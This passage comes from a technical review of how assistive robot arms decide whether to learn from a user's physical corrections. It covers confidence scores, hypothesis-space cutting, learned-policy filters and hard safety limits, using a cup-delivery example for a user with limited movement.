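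Explained pushes scored significantly higher than unexplained ones (F(1,521) = 9.91, p = 0.0017). Unexplained pushes scored close to zero, while scores for explained pushes varied much more, which the researchers attributed to differences in how well people pushed. Even the unexplained pushes noticeably changed the features the robot knew about, so a robot that learned from every push would have drawn false lessons from them.

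This result is weaker evidence for using β̂ as a gate than the p-value suggests. With an F of 9.91 and 521 degrees of freedom, whether a push is explained or unexplained accounts for only about 2% of the variation in β̂. That figure may understate how well the two groups separate, because the explained scores are so spread out. But the analysis compares averages, and a designer needs to know how often the test misjudges a single push. The wide spread suggests that some well-meant, explainable pushes also score low.

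The second study tested the whole method while the robot was learning, with another twelve people aged 18 to 30, ten of whom had a technical background. Each person worked with two versions of the robot, one that always made the full update and one that scaled the update by situational confidence. In two of the four tasks the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other two it held the cup at the wrong angle. For each problem, the robot had the relevant feature in one task and lacked it in the other. The researchers showed people the faulty path and then the one they should teach.

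Bobu and colleagues measured regret, the difference between the features of the ideal path and those of the path the robot followed. Situational confidence significantly lowered regret when the robot lacked the feature (p = 0.001) but made no significant difference when the robot had it (p = 0.9991). It also made the robot's weights shift around less in response to corrections its features could not explain (p = 0.0025), which suggests that people spent less time pushing the robot one way and then back. In a questionnaire, people reported less unintended learning with situational confidence (p = 0.0046), on items such as whether they had to undo their own corrections.

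Participants reported no significant difference in whether the robot did the task as they wanted (p = 0.348) or understood what they wanted (p = 0.46). This is expected, because the method can't supply a missing feature and only stops the robot from making something else worse.

With twelve participants, the lack of a significant difference on explained corrections is only modest evidence that the method has no drawback there. The participants were also very similar to the people whose pushes were used to fit the curves. Someone with a spinal cord injury might produce quite different scores, so the designer would need to fit the curves to that person's own pushes during calibration.

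Bobu and colleagues' public code, *beta adaptive pHRI*, lets an assessor switch between the full update, an update to one feature at a time, and an update scaled by confidence. It runs on Ubuntu 14.04 and Python 2.7, so porting it to a current system will probably take some time.

### When the wrong feature fits

The clearest failure in the 2020 paper comes from demonstrations in which twelve people guided the arm as it moved a coffee cup from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot had features for efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to the laptop.

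Bobu and colleagues' method produced the results it should in two tests. When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. When they asked people to keep the cup away from their own bodies, for which the robot had no feature, confidence was low for every setting of the weights.

The researchers then repeated the second request with the person starting from a different position. Some of the paths that kept the cup away from the person's body now also kept it well away from the laptop. The robot inferred from such a path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. Other people took a short route close to the laptop, and the robot's confidence stayed low. When the researchers combined all twelve demonstrations, the robot's confidence was low, though it still slightly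 favored the laptop explanation.

Pushes can fail in the same way. Suppose a laptop is on the tray, on the same side of the cup as the user's face. When she pushes the cup away from her face, she also pushes it almost directly away from the laptop. Her push is very close to the one that would produce the same change in the laptop feature with the least effort, so β̂ is high and the robot learns to avoid the laptop. Bobu and colleagues point out that this may be good enough for the task, since the cup does stay away from her. But when somebody puts the laptop away, the arm will come close to her face again, and she won't know why.

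More recent methods haven't solved this problem. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, the researchers placed an irrelevant cup next to a laptop that the robot was supposed to avoid, then tried to teach the robot which object mattered by moving its arm. All four models they tested learned to avoid the area where the two objects had first stood, rather than the laptop itself. The researchers then kept the robot's motion fixed and moved the laptop instead. One model, which describes the scene by the gripper's position relative to each object, came close to the right answer. Two others avoided too wide an area, and the fourth could not connect what it learned to the laptop at all. The researchers produced all the examples themselves, so it is unclear how well ordinary people could teach a robot this way.

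A user with limited movement can't easily move the laptop herself. A caregiver could move it for her, or the robot could ask her, for example, whether this path would be fine if the laptop weren't there. Her answer would distinguish between the two explanations without her having to push the robot again.

More data also helps if it is varied. Bobu and colleagues regard explanations that fit by luck as perhaps the biggest limitation of their approach. They note that the problem gets worse as the robot's hypothesis space grows, because some objective will nearly always fit a single input. Twelve demonstrations from twelve people gave the robot some variety. But a single wheelchair user whose tray and laptop are always in the same place may push the robot a hundred times without helping it tell the two features apart.

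### A missing feature or an imprecise push

A low score has at least two possible causes. The robot may lack the feature the user cares about, or it may have that feature but the user pushed in a way the model did not predict. Bobu and colleagues state that their method can't distinguish between the two.

They found the second cause in another set of demonstrations, where they asked people to keep the cup close to the table, which the robot had a feature for. Under the robot's model, the best path immediately lowers the cup to just above the table and keeps it at that height. Most people lowered it gradually, which is smoother and more natural, so the robot treated their demonstrations as noisy. It could not clearly identify the right weights from a single demonstration, although it did so from all twelve together. These people had moved the arm as they intended, but the model was wrong about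 what a good demonstration looks like.

Wang and colleagues object more broadly that models of this kind treat a correction as the outcome of optimisation and leave out the intent and circumstances behind it. The assumption that a user will choose the push with the least effort is especially doubtful when her movement is limited. The formula measures effort by the torque on the robot's joints. Pushing straight down might take the least torque but be impossible for her. The easiest correction for her might be to hook her wrist over the gripper and drag it toward her, which the robot would calculate as a large waste of effort.

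The strength of a push also affects the score. If two pushes have the same aim, the weaker one scores higher, because wasted effort grows with the square of the force. The table shows this effect using the same invented curves as before.

| Push | Squared effort | Least effort for the same change | β̂ | Probability that the features explain it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well aimed | 10 | 9.5 | 7 | 94% |
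| Well aimed, twice as strong | 40 | 38 | 1.75 | 51% |
| Badly aimed | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 8% |
| Badly aimed, half as strong | 2.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 57% |
| Aimed equally at two known features | 10 | 5 for each | 0.7 for each | 14% for each |

The test will therefore tend to treat a weak user's pushes as explained, whether or not they are. If the designer fits the curves to able-bodied people, who push harder, the test will seldom reject a weak user's corrections, and the robot will learn the false lessons that the test was supposed to prevent. Weakness lowers the score only when it worsens her aim enough to outweigh the effect of the smaller force, for instance if she has to throw her weight against the arm to move it at all.

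A strong spasm in a random direction will score low, which is useful if the earlier check missed it. But a spasm that pulls the cup straight toward her chest could score high if the robot has a feature for the cup's distance from her.

The last row of the table shows a side effect of scoring each feature separately. A user who pushes the cup down and away from the laptop in one movement may be correcting two features the robot knows about. When the robot scores the push against either feature alone, half of her effort looks wasted, so it will probably learn little about either. People with enough strength could make the two corrections one after the other, but a user who tires quickly has good reason to combine them.

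A designer can fix part of this by using the ratio ‖u*‖²/‖u‖² instead of the difference. The ratio is 0.95 for both well-aimed pushes in the table and 0.3 for both badly aimed ones, regardless of strength. The designer would still need to fit curves to the user, and for very light touches the ratio would mostly reflect sensor noise.

Waiting until the contact ends would help here, as it does in the first check. Bobu and colleagues' robot starts its update as soon as it detects a push and ignores further torque until it has replanned, so someone whose hand lands awkwardly and then straightens out may get an unfairly low score.

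The robot can't tell from any of this what caused a particular low score. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe a closely related problem with demonstrations. They give each feature its own β because people may attend closely to some aspects of a task and neglect others. In their model, the probability of a demonstration depends on a feature's weight only through the product of that weight and its β. For a person who doesn't care about the laptop, the laptop feature's weight is near zero. For one who cares but was concentrating on keeping the cup upright, its β is near zero. The product is about zero in both cases, so the robot can't distinguish them from the data and has to ask the person.

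Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a Franka arm by hand. When the robot named the feature it was unsure about before requesting more demonstrations, what it learned improved slightly, by 0.021 on a scale where 1 is the whole range from the worst path to the best. Without being told the feature, people gave extra demonstrations that made the result worse, by 0.018 when the robot explained nothing and by 0.016 when it first showed what it currently planned to do.

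The robot in that study already had the feature it asked about, and the researchers made sure it always named the right one. A robot can't name a feature it lacks, but it can make limited use of the finding by first asking about the features it knows ("Did you want the cup lower?"). A yes suggests the push was imprecise. A no makes a missing feature more likely, though a no could also mean she didn't intend the push at all.

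### Dismissing the correction or asking about it

Bobu and colleagues suggest that an assistive robot could dismiss a correction it can't explain, and that a robot sharing a job with a person, such as moving an object, could stop and ask for clarification. They offer these as examples and did not test them. The robot in their user study learned less from corrections it couldn't explain, but it did not discard them outright or ask about them.

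Dismissal has the advantage that the user doesn't have to do anything at that moment, and if the push was a slip, nothing more needs to happen. But if she pushed because she wanted something different, the robot will dismiss the same correction at every delivery. Lowering the threshold doesn't help her, because the robot still has no feature for what she wants.

*Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes the alternative. The robot computes the same β̂, and if it falls below a threshold, the robot asks the person to teach it a new feature. It adds that feature with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push and learns from it. The procedure depends on the person knowing what she was trying to correct. That is a reasonable assumption for a deliberate push, but if the push was a spasm, she was not trying to correct anything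 and has no feature to teach.

Whether to ask depends on how often an unexplained push expresses a lasting wish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that answering a question costs the user half as much effort as a push, and that teaching a feature takes ten guided motions, each costing as much as two pushes. If the robot dismisses a real wish, she repeats the push 42 times a week, as in the earlier example. Let q be the chance that an unexplained push expresses such a wish. Over one week, asking costs less than dismissing if

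0.5 + 20q < 42q

which is true when q is above about 2.3%, or one push in 44. The threshold is this low because the question is cheap and a wish repeats. But if spasms produce 200 unexplained pushes a week and she has one new wish in that time, q is only about 0.5%. A robot that asked about every push would then be a burden, and it should leave most of them alone unless they recur. The case for dismissal is therefore strongest for a user whose accidents often get past the first check.

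Some evidence supports the assumption that answering questions takes little effort. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), 12 people answered by choosing which of two simulated motions they preferred. They rated the physical demand at 3.8 on average, compared with 31.7 among 12 others who had guided an arm by hand in the earlier study. Overall workload was also lower, at 17.4 against 24.2, but that difference wasn't significant, and it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7 when the researchers left out physical demand. For a user who finds pushing hard but can speak or press a switch, physical demand probably matters most. But the participants were 24 years old on average, and they answered ten questions per task, far more than anyone would want to answer just to get a drink.

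Asking about the wrong thing can also do harm. In simulations, when the robot wrongly concluded that people had taught it a feature poorly, it discarded what it had learned about that feature, and its choices were worse until new answers made up for the loss. A robot that mistakes an imprecise push for a gap in its knowledge could do similar harm, so it should leave the existing weights unchanged until it has an answer.

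When the user pushes the arm carrying her cup, it would be better for the arm to comply for the rest of the delivery and for the robot to save the correction for later. Under the original proposals, the robot would either stop to ask, which would leave a full cup over her lap while she tried to explain, or dismiss the push, which would discard the only evidence that its features are incomplete. Once she has had her drink, the robot can ask whether she meant to change something. If she says yes but rejects each of the features it can name, it has to ask an open question next.

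## Finding a missing concept over many corrections, and in robots without named features

A robot that judges corrections one at a time can miss a gap in its features that would be obvious from a week of corrections. Suppose the user wants the cup carried low, except when her laptop is open on the tray, and the robot has a feature for height but none for the laptop. On an ordinary day she pushes the cup straight down from 40 cm to 30 cm and, as in the earlier example, the height weight rises from 0.20 to 0.30 and the next plan runs at 35 cm. The next day the laptop is open, so she pushes the cup straight up to 45 cm, and the weight falls back to 0.20. Both pushes are well directed for changing the cup's height, so each gets a high situational confidence. But no single height weight explains both, so the robot will keep switching between the two weights as long as she keeps correcting it.

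To notice this, the robot has to keep track of which settings are still compatible with everything she has done so far.

### Cutting away possible limits

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, describe a robot that keeps such a record. It uses model predictive control (MPC), which means that it plans a short way ahead, takes the first step and plans again. From corrections it learns a limit that its plans must respect. (Unlike a protected constraint, this limit comes from the user.) The limit is a weighted sum of features:

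g(plan) = φ₀ + θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … ≤ 0

The robot chooses the plan that minimises

B = J − γ ln(−g)

where J is the cost of the task and γ is a positive number. The second term grows without bound as the plan approaches the limit, which keeps the robot inside it.

The method assumes that a correction points, on average, in a direction that lowers B under the limit the user has in mind, and that the user steps in while the plan is still within that limit. Each assumption gives a linear inequality in the parameters θ, so each correction rules out part of the space of possible parameters. The method uses only the direction of a push, so a weak user's light push counts as much as a hard one, but so does an unintended tremor.

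With two parameters, the space is like a square map. Distance east represents how strictly the robot limits the cup's height, and distance north represents how strictly it limits its speed, each from 0 to 8. The robot starts in the middle, at (4, 4). The user nudges the cup down, which implies a height limit stricter than 4, so the robot discards the western half and moves to the middle of what is left, at (6, 4). Then she holds the arm back, which implies a stricter speed limit, so the robot discards the southern half of what is left and moves to (6, 6). The two corrections have reduced the map from 64 square units to 16. Real cuts are usually diagonal, because one push can affect both limits, but they always pass through the robot's current position. The robot's plan is already the best one for the parameters at that position, so a person who had them in mind would have no reason to push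 it either way.

Xie and colleagues place the robot at the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining region. They cite a result that each cut then leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume, where r is the number of parameters. Suppose the settings the user would accept include a ball of radius ρ. If every cut is right, the region always contains that ball, so it can't shrink below the ball's volume. The robot must therefore reach an acceptable setting within

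K = ln(V_ball / V₀) / ln(1 − 1/r)

corrections, rounded up, where V₀ is the volume of the starting region. If the acceptable settings lie outside the starting region, the remaining region shrinks onto the edge of the starting one. So after K − 1 corrections the robot checks whether its estimate is very close to that edge, and if it is, declares that the hypothesis space is wrong.

They tried both cases on a simulated pendulum with two parameters and simulated corrections. With a starting square 8 units wide and ρ = 0.02, all ten runs converged within 17 corrections. Over 50 runs the average was 11.76 corrections, compared with about 240 for a method that also used the size of each correction. When they shrank the square so that it left out the right answer, the estimate moved to the edge and the robot stopped after the seventh correction.

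The bound they report for the first case is 17.28, but their formula gives about 15.6 for these numbers. Leaving out the factor π in the area of a circle gives 17.28. The claim about volume also can't be exactly true with two parameters, since it would require every cut to remove at least half. A diagonal cut turns the square into a triangle, and a line through the triangle's centre, parallel to one side, can leave five ninths of it. These errors are small, but a designer should allow a few corrections more than K before drawing any conclusion.

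### What the certificate doesn't cover

The proof about the edge assumes that the right parameters exist outside the starting region, but when the robot lacks a concept, no parameters are right. The table tracks the map's height axis in four invented cases.

| What the user wants | Robot's successive estimates | Edge check |
|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 4, 6, 7, 6.5 | Silent, correctly |
| 10, which is off the map | 4, 6, 7, 7.5, 7.75 | Reports a problem, correctly |
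| 7 on ordinary days, 2 when the laptop is open | 4, 6, 5, 5.5, 5.25 | Silent, wrongly |
| 6.5, but her first nudge was a slip | 4, 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 | Silent, wrongly |

In the third case the corrections contradict each other, but the region never becomes empty. Every cut passes through its centre and leaves part of it on each side. The estimate settles at about 5.3, which is wrong on both kinds of day. Under the published algorithm, the robot would accept this as the learned limit.

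The number of corrections is a better warning sign. If some setting in the region were acceptable and every correction were sound, she would have nothing left to correct after about K corrections. If she is still correcting the robot after that, at least one of those conditions must be false, and the robot should stop cutting the region and ask her.

However, K can be too large for this to help. Xie and colleagues tested the method with 15 university students in two simulated games. Using a keyboard, the students taught a drone to fly through a gate in one game and a robot arm to reach through a slot in the other. Each student made ten attempts at each game, and an attempt failed if it took more than 25 corrections or the student gave up. The success rate was 89.3% in both games, with an average of 15.7 corrections per success for the drone and 16.5 for the arm. The same students then taught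 a real Franka arm to pour water into a sink while moving past it, correcting the arm by hand. Each student had five attempts, with at most 15 corrections per attempt. They succeeded in 84.0% of attempts, with an average of 6.88 corrections per success.

These are good results for teaching a robot quickly, but they don't test the certificate. The drone's limit had 20 parameters, each starting between −80 and 100. Even if the acceptable settings filled the largest ball that fits in that region, K would be about 340, far more than the 25 corrections allowed. The students succeeded sooner because the robot didn't need to learn the whole limit. All the targets were above the gate, so people mostly corrected the drone near the gate's top edge, and the learned limit matched only that edge. Xie and colleagues expect the drone to fail if someone puts a target lower down.

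### What one mistaken correction does

The last row of the table shows the effect of a single slip. Her mistaken first nudge discards the half of the map that contains the right answer, and no later correction can restore it. Her good corrections then push the estimate toward the line of that first cut, which is in the middle of the original map, where the edge check can't detect it. With slanted cuts, the estimate can also end up where that line meets the edge, and the robot would then wrongly report that the original map was missing the right hypothesis.

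In *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that a single false answer permanently removes the true objective in a related method, where people compare pairs of motions instead of correcting one. If 5% of a user's corrections were mistaken, 16 cuts would include at least one mistake 56% of the time.

Xie and colleagues name wrong cuts, caused by users' mistakes, as the main reason for failure in their user studies. One participant sent the drone up at the start and never recovered. The assumption about timing adds a problem for a user who moves slowly, because the cup may already have crossed her limit when she pushes it. She pushes in the right direction, but the robot also concludes that the plan she interrupted was acceptable, so it discards the limit she wants. Xie and colleagues expect people to use an emergency stop when the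 robot has gone too far, which would avoid the wrong cut but teach the robot nothing.

Other evidence casts some doubt on the assumption that corrections improve the robot's behavior. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight people correcting a simulated robot in three tasks, including about 40,000 time steps under human control. It used a separately trained model to estimate how promising each state was. Corrections did not consistently raise this estimate, and by the same measure, people chose worse actions when correcting the robot than when giving full demonstrations. They tended to step in when progress had stalled for a while, rather than in response to one bad action.

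This does not refute the assumption, because the model measured progress on the task, not safety. Someone may also have been starting on a different good solution, such as grasping an object from the other side. And Xie and colleagues make only the weak assumption that the average correction falls in the correct half of all possible directions. But the robot makes each cut permanently, so one bad correction can eliminate the right answer even if the user's corrections are right on average.

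The 2025 method addresses this by collecting answers in batches and keeping every setting that agrees with most of them. For a batch of three answers with at most one mistake, the robot keeps any setting that agrees with at least two. In a simulated walking task with 30% false answers, the method scored 417, compared with 277 for a standard method and 473 for a robot given the true objective. With no false answers, the two methods did about equally well. However, a program supplied the answers, and the researchers set the tolerance for mistakes to match the known error rate.

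A designer would not know how often corrections are wrong, and should set the tolerance for mistakes well above the best guess. If each correction has a 20% chance of being wrong, a batch of ten will contain more than two mistakes about 32% of the time, but more than four only about 3% of the time. A higher tolerance makes each cut smaller, so the user has to make more corrections. If she tires easily, it may be better for the robot to check whether its estimate has settled at the edge of one early cut. That cut may be wrong, and the robot can ask her about that one correction.

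### When there is no list of features

Many newer robots have no named features. A neural network called a policy, trained on demonstrations, takes in camera images and produces motion directly. Such a robot can't compute the least effort needed to change a feature, and it has no map of weights to cut. A designer needs another way to tell whether a correction lies within what the robot can already represent.

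A robot can instead use novelty, setting aside corrections that look very unlike its policy's own behaviour. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), which covers learning across 96 robots, includes a filter of this kind. During training on human interventions, about 5–10% of the samples had a very high loss, meaning that the policy predicted the human's action badly. The researchers left the worst of these out of each update, but warned that a high loss does not by itself show that the human was wrong. This is a serious objection to using the filter as a gate, because a spasm and a request for something the policy has never learned can both produce a high loss. The filter will therefore tend to discard the corrections that could reveal a missing concept.

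Disagreement between models is another possible signal. A designer can train several policies on the same data and check whether they propose different motions. Heo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-DAgger*, compared signals of this kind on a real arm that pushed cubes along two shelves. They replayed 50 recorded runs per shelf and used each method to pick the 15 that most needed help. They then counted how often the method's first request for help came in a run that later failed, at a time relevant to the failure. This happened in 63.3% of cases for disagreement between three policies and in 70.0% for disagreement between one policy's successive predictions.

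Their policy blends five sub-networks, one for each phase of the task. A simpler signal is the entropy of this blend, which measures the policy's uncertainty about the current phase. Without knowledge of the phases, this signal was right in only 3.3% of cases, because entropy also rises when the robot moves normally from one phase to the next. It was right in 83.3% of cases when the researchers made the robot ignore those normal transitions.

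Heo and colleagues use these signals to decide when to ask for a correction, which is easier than deciding whether to accept one. If the models disagree when the user pushes, the robot was unsure and her push is probably useful. If the models agree and she pushes the other way, she may have slipped, or the models may all lack the same concept because they learned from the same data.

### Checking a correction against known successes

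A robot can also judge a correction by whether it leads to a good outcome. The crudest way is to wait for the result. *Human-in-the-loop Online Rejection Sampling for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) keeps an episode that contains human corrections only if it ends in success. But a delivery can succeed despite a spasm, and a user may correct a delivery that would have succeeded anyway, because she dislikes how the robot is moving the cup.

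Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failure*, check single moments instead. A model, not a user, generated the corrections in their study. For each moment in a failed run, the robot searches for a moment in a successful run that looks similar and has similar predicted progress. If none is close enough, it makes no correction. Otherwise it generates several alternative actions, predicts the result of each and picks the most promising. It then trains on the chosen action as a good example only if the predicted gain is large enough.

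The researchers labelled 37 failed episodes to see which ones passed these checks.

| Type of failure | Episodes | Frames with a close enough match | Frames that passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small deviation from a successful run | 14 | 68% | 55% |
| Larger deviation | 15 | 38% | 24% |
| Unrecoverable | 8 | 23% | 18% |

In an unrecoverable episode, the scene has changed so much that the robot can no longer complete the task, so the filter should ideally reject every frame. The search for a match rejected 77% of these frames, but 18% passed every check and went into training. The frames that passed came from three of the eight episodes and made up about 7% of all the training corrections. The filter also became stricter as the robot strayed further from past successes, even when it could still have recovered. It would probably also be stricter with corrections from a user whose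 wishes differ from what the robot has done before.

Some filtering is still much better than none. Across five tasks, the policy succeeded 62.7% of the time without any generated corrections and 85.3% with the ones the models ranked highest. It succeeded 52.0% of the time with corrections chosen at random from the same candidates and 48.0% with the lowest-ranked ones, so learning from bad corrections was worse than learning from none.

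These rates may not hold for a user's pushes. The models that checked the generated corrections had already picked them over other candidates, which probably helped them pass, and a user's pushes aren't preselected this way. The models also assess only whether the robot will complete the task, so they can't distinguish a user's preference from a slip if the cup arrives either way.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) comes closest to the original feature test. The robot samples several plans from its policy, predicts how each would turn out and describes the outcomes in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then compares them with what the person asked for, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Such models are often overconfident, so the researchers calibrate the answers on labelled examples. The robot keeps every option that scores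 above a threshold, chosen so that the right ones are included at a rate the designer sets, such as 90%. If one plan remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the person which she meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks her to show it what to do.

This method separates an unclear request from a missing ability, which situational confidence alone can't do. It needs an instruction in words, so a designer would first have to turn a push into a description, such as "keep the cup further from my face". The guarantee also holds only if the labelled examples resemble the robot's actual use, and examples from other people's kitchens may not resemble hers.

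### Using corrections to guide exploration

A robot can also learn from a correction without copying it. *When, Where, and What to Correct* describes adaptive residual correction, a method that leaves the original policy unchanged and learns a small adjustment to add to it. A person first uses a handheld controller to correct the robot in eight to ten runs per task. The robot uses the timing of these corrections to learn when an adjustment may be needed, and their directions to learn which combinations of joint movements are worth trying. It then practises by itself within those bounds, and a reward for completing the task determines which adjustment it keeps.

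The bounds were tight. The arm has seven joints, but two or three directions accounted for at least 96% of the squared size of people's corrections. After two rounds of practice, successes out of 12 attempts per task rose from 7 to 12 for stacking trays, from 3 to 7 for inserting a marker, and from 2 to 8 for stacking cups. The overall success rate rose from 33.3% to 75.0%. A version that learned to copy the same corrections succeeded 3, 5 and 3 times, respectively, so it did worse than the uncorrected robot at stacking trays.

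The copying version could move all seven joints freely, which may explain part of the gap. When the researchers restricted it to the same directions as the reward-trained version, its median adjustment was still 0.52 degrees, against 0.14 for the reward-trained version. They did not report how often the restricted version completed the tasks.

Teegavarapu and colleagues use corrections in a similar way. Their robot gets a small bonus for actions a person took while correcting it, which makes it favor those actions, but the bonus matters less as corrections become rarer. On three tasks with a real robot arm, its success rate was 10 to 50 percentage points higher than with other methods, though only one person gave the corrections.

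Both methods are attractive for a gate because one bad correction does limited damage. The robot treats the correction as something to try, and can reject it based on the reward. But both methods need a reward that reflects what the person wants. The user with the cup is correcting how it reaches her, and her reactions are the only measure of that. The arm also can't be allowed to practise, making small errors, with a full cup next to her face.

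The robot could still use the directions of her corrections to choose what to ask her. If most of her unexplained pushes move the cup the same way, it can show her two simulated deliveries that differ in that direction and ask which she prefers. If the pushes share a direction only because her spasms do, she would probably have no preference between the two.

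## Keeping safety limits that corrections cannot relax

A correction can pass every check described so far and still teach the robot something dangerous. Suppose the robot has a feature for how close the cup comes to the user's face, and her arm tends to pull the cup slightly toward her as she takes it. Each pull looks deliberate and the closeness feature explains it well, so situational confidence is high. If the robot learns from every pull, the cup will come a little closer at each delivery.

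How far this can go depends on how the designer has written down the safety distance. The simplest way is to make it a penalty in the learned objective. Let D be the smallest distance between the cup and her face, in centimetres. In this invented example, a larger D makes her lean further, which costs D²/20, while the penalty on closeness takes θ off the cost for each centimetre of distance:

cost = D²/20 − θD

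This is lowest at D = 10θ, so a weight of 1.0 stops the cup 10 cm from her face. The closeness feature is −D, so a push that brings the cup 0.8 cm closer raises the feature by 0.8. With α = 0.25, the update rule lowers the weight by 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. If she makes the same small push at each delivery, the weight falls to 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0, and the planned distance falls from 10 cm to 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0. After five pushes, which moved the cup 4 cm in total, the robot has learned to touch her face with the cup. A sixth push would make the weight negative, and smaller distances would then score better.

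The update rule treats this weight exactly like the weight on the cup's height over the tray. To protect the distance, the designer needs something the rule can't change.

### Three ways to protect a limit

One remedy is to set a minimum for the face weight. With a minimum of 0.6, the pushes above can bring the cup no closer than 6 cm. But leaning also has a weight, which the example fixed at 1. If other corrections raise it to 3, the optimal distance becomes 10 × 0.6 / 3 = 2 cm, even though the face weight never fell below its minimum. The designer would have to bound every weight that competes with the face weight, and recalculate the bounds whenever the robot gained a feature.

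A hard constraint in the planner avoids this. The planner considers only plans in which D is at least 6 cm, so no combination of weights can outbid the limit. However, this protects the plan and not the stored weight. If she makes ten pushes toward herself, the weight falls to −1.0 while the plan stays at 6 cm. When she later wants the cup further away, her first eight pushes only bring the weight back to 0.6, and the plan doesn't move until the ninth. (Control engineers call a similar problem windup.)

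The gate can prevent this by testing each update before storing it. It plans the usual deliveries in simulation, using the new weights with the constraint switched off. If any plan would cross the limit, the gate shrinks the update until none does. In the example, the weight would stop at 0.6, and one push the other way would move the cup.

A plan made before the delivery can't allow for a user who leans forward halfway through, so the arm also needs a filter on its commands while it moves. Wu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Embodiment Meets Environment*, describe a filter of this kind for care robots. They write each limit as a quantity h that is positive on the safe side, such as h = D − 6, and require that

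rate of change of h ≥ −κh

where κ is a positive number. If κ is 2 per second, the cup may approach at up to 20 cm a second when it is 16 cm away, at 4 cm a second when it is 8 cm away, and not at all at 6 cm. At each moment the filter looks for the command closest to the one the robot wanted to send that still satisfies every hard limit. Preferences, such as not blocking the user's view of the television, go in as soft limits, which the filter may break at a cost. The calculation takes less than a third of a millisecond, even with 1,000 limits.

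The mathematical guarantee accounts only for the arm's own movement, so a user whose head jerks forward can cross the limit before the arm backs away. Wu and colleagues also cap how far the filter may depart from the original command, so sometimes no command satisfies both the cap and the limits, and the designer has to decide what the arm does then. They acknowledge that safety depends on the cameras locating people and objects correctly.

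In their simulations of 130 homes, a Kinova arm met all its constraints in 65.9% to 96.1% of time steps, depending on the task, compared with 30.7% to 45.8% when it ran the same skills without constraints. The lowest figure was for bathing someone in bed. These figures include the soft limits, so they don't measure how often the arm broke a hard one.

| Remedy | What it protects | What can get past it |
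|---|---|---|
| Floor under the weight | The weight itself | Growth in competing weights |
| Hard constraint in the planner | Every plan | Movement after planning |
| Filter on commands | Every command the arm sends | Camera errors and sudden movements by the user |

An arm that brings cups to people's faces should have both the hard constraint and the filter. The floor adds little once those are in place. The filter also has to cover pushes by hand. Temporary compliance applies only within safety limits, so the arm should yield to her hand and then stiffen as the cup nears the limit.

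### Learning inside fixed limits

Once the hard limits are in place, the robot still needs room to learn what the user likes. Silver, Jenamani and colleagues (2025), in *Coloring Between the Lines*, give it that room without letting it touch the limits. For each request, their robot sets up a list of things to choose, such as where to put the plate, how to position the arm and what signal should start a bite. It also sets up a list of tests that the choices must pass. Engineers write the fixed tests, C, which require for example that the arm can reach its target without a collision. Learning adds further tests, C_p, such as that the arm blocks no more of the user's view than she tolerates. The robot must find a plan that passes them all:

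plans allowed by C ∪ C_p = (plans allowed by C) ∩ (plans allowed by C_p)

The intersection of two sets is never larger than either set. If the fixed tests allow 40 plans and the learned ones rule out 30 of those, 10 remain. If the robot then learns something badly wrong and drops all its learned tests, it can still choose only from the original 40. For the cup, the rule that D is at least 6 cm would go in C. Her preferred range, say 9 to 12 cm, would go in C_p, and her corrections could widen it down to 6 cm but not to 5.

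Some of the learned tests have the form θ₀ ≤ f ≤ θ₁, where f is a measurement such as how far she has to reach. The robot estimates θ₀ and θ₁ from her reactions to earlier choices. Other tests are short written summaries of her tastes that a language model uses.

The learned tests are much less protected than the fixed ones. When the robot has permission to explore, it stops treating the learned tests as requirements and picks the plan whose outcome under them is most uncertain, subject only to C. This is an efficient way to learn a preference, such as whether a user likes barbecue sauce. But if a user has taught the robot to keep away from a painful shoulder, the robot might go near the shoulder to find out where the boundary lies. A limit like that belongs in C, even though only one user needs it.

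The same goes for the fallback when no plan passes every test. Silver and colleagues' robot can drop the learned tests and plan again with only the fixed ones. They tried this in a simulated kitchen that often lacked the ingredients for the meal the user wanted. With replanning, the robot always served a meal but met the user's preferences only 21% of the time. Without replanning, it scored 95% on preferences but completed only 31% of its tasks. They suggest that the robot tell the user about the problem and offer the unpersonalised version, which seems right for both meals and cups. But dropping every learned test is crude, and they mention finding the fewest tests to remove as future work.

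The rest of the evidence is about how well the robot learns, not how safe it is. In three simulated tasks (cooking, cleaning and fetching books), with ten runs each, the method suited the simulated user better and sooner than four alternatives. One alternative always kept to what it had already learned. In the book task, it settled on the first book and the first handover position that worked, and never learned what else the user liked or could reach.

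In a web study, 60 people aged 19 to 68, 13 of whom had been fed as adults, went through five imagined meals. They compared the method's choices with those of a robot that didn't personalise, and preferred the method's choices at every meal after the first (p < 0.005). Another participant completed four meals on the website and ate the fifth with a real robot arm. The arm moved the plate to keep the participant's view clear, and when the researchers added a drink, it applied what it had learned about the view to the drink.

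These results are encouraging for personalisation, but the method's safety depends on the logic of the intersection and on whether the engineers wrote C correctly. Silver and colleagues acknowledge this and call for methods to verify it.

### Checking a change before the robot uses it

The engineers can also make C too strict. *FEAST*, a mealtime robot from the same Cornell laboratory, gives a rare record of this happening in someone's home.

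*FEAST* (Jenamani, Silver and colleagues, 2025) lets users change the robot's behaviour in ordinary language. A language model turns a request such as "feed me as fast as you can" into changes to named settings, each with a permitted range. Speed, for instance, can be low, medium or high, and one waiting time can be anything from 5 to 100. The only steps the model can add to a task are a pause, a wait for a gesture, and a retreat of the arm from a position the researchers have tested. A separate program checks every change against these rules. If a change fails, the robot keeps its old setting and reports the failure.

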